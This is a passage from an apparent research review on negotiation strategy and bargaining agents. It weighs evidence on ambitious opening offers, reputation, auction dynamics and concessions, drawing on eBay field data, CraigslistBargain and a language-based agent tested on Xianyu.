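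The harm anchoring does to future dealings may be the easiest to miss. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) found that buyers who used the anchoring tactic made more profit from the immediate deal, but their counterparts were less willing to negotiate with them again. When negotiators could deal with several others in a market, the tactic led to more impasses and reduced total profit. The same article cites research by Tinsley and colleagues (2002) in which experienced negotiators earned more than others, except when they had a reputation for being self-serving.

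A dialogue agent rewarded only at the end of each conversation cannot learn that hard bargaining can hurt later negotiations, because its next training partner does not know how it treated the last one. A seller on a site with reviews, or with regular customers, might want the reward to cover several negotiations with the same person.

High prices may also drive away people who never start a conversation. *Start low or start high* compares auctions with negotiations, which usually have a fixed number of participants. Starting high tends to lead to a high final price in a negotiation, but in an auction a low starting price can lead to a higher final one because it attracts more bidders, who then take the competition as a sign of value. An online listing shares features of both. CraigslistBargain gives every seller a buyer who has to respond, so an agent trained on it can't learn how many buyers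 its asking price would have put off.

### Language agents with real customers

Kong and colleagues (2025) tested *FishBargain*, a language-based bargaining agent, with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. According to Bergemann and colleagues, the system combines separate modules for reading prices, planning and writing without changing the language model's weights. The test therefore doesn't show how people respond to bargaining habits that a language model acquires through reinforcement learning.

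The eBay agent does not settle this either, because it never had to explain a refusal. Words might make a firm price more insulting, or they might soften it, as when a seller says that another buyer is coming to see the item. The eBay data cannot distinguish these cases because they omit the message text.

### Refusing to concede

People seem to tolerate an ambitious opening offer better when concessions follow. On eBay, bargainers usually answer a concession with one of their own, so a bargainer who never concedes loses that benefit. Fong and Waisman found that buyers were more likely to make another counter-offer when the seller had conceded more, so a concession can keep a buyer in the negotiation. This is consistent with the success of o3, which opened very high and then came down quickly, and with people's refusal to deal with the unyielding agents of 2018.

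Most of this case against never conceding is indirect. In the field data, people may concede because they already expect a deal, which would make concessions look more effective than they are. Green and Plunkett also trained a seller that holds to the posted price when a buyer has already come close to it. They report that the seller gains from doing so, which is a counterexample to the idea that every offer deserves a concession.

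The evidence supports a bargainer who opens ambitiously within the range people use, keeps negotiating when there is a chance of a better price, and stands firm when the other side has shown that it can pay. It does not support repeating one demand to everyone. A seller who holds out for $100 may well get it from a buyer who has offered $90, but will lose a buyer who has only $70 to spend, even if $70 would have been a good price.
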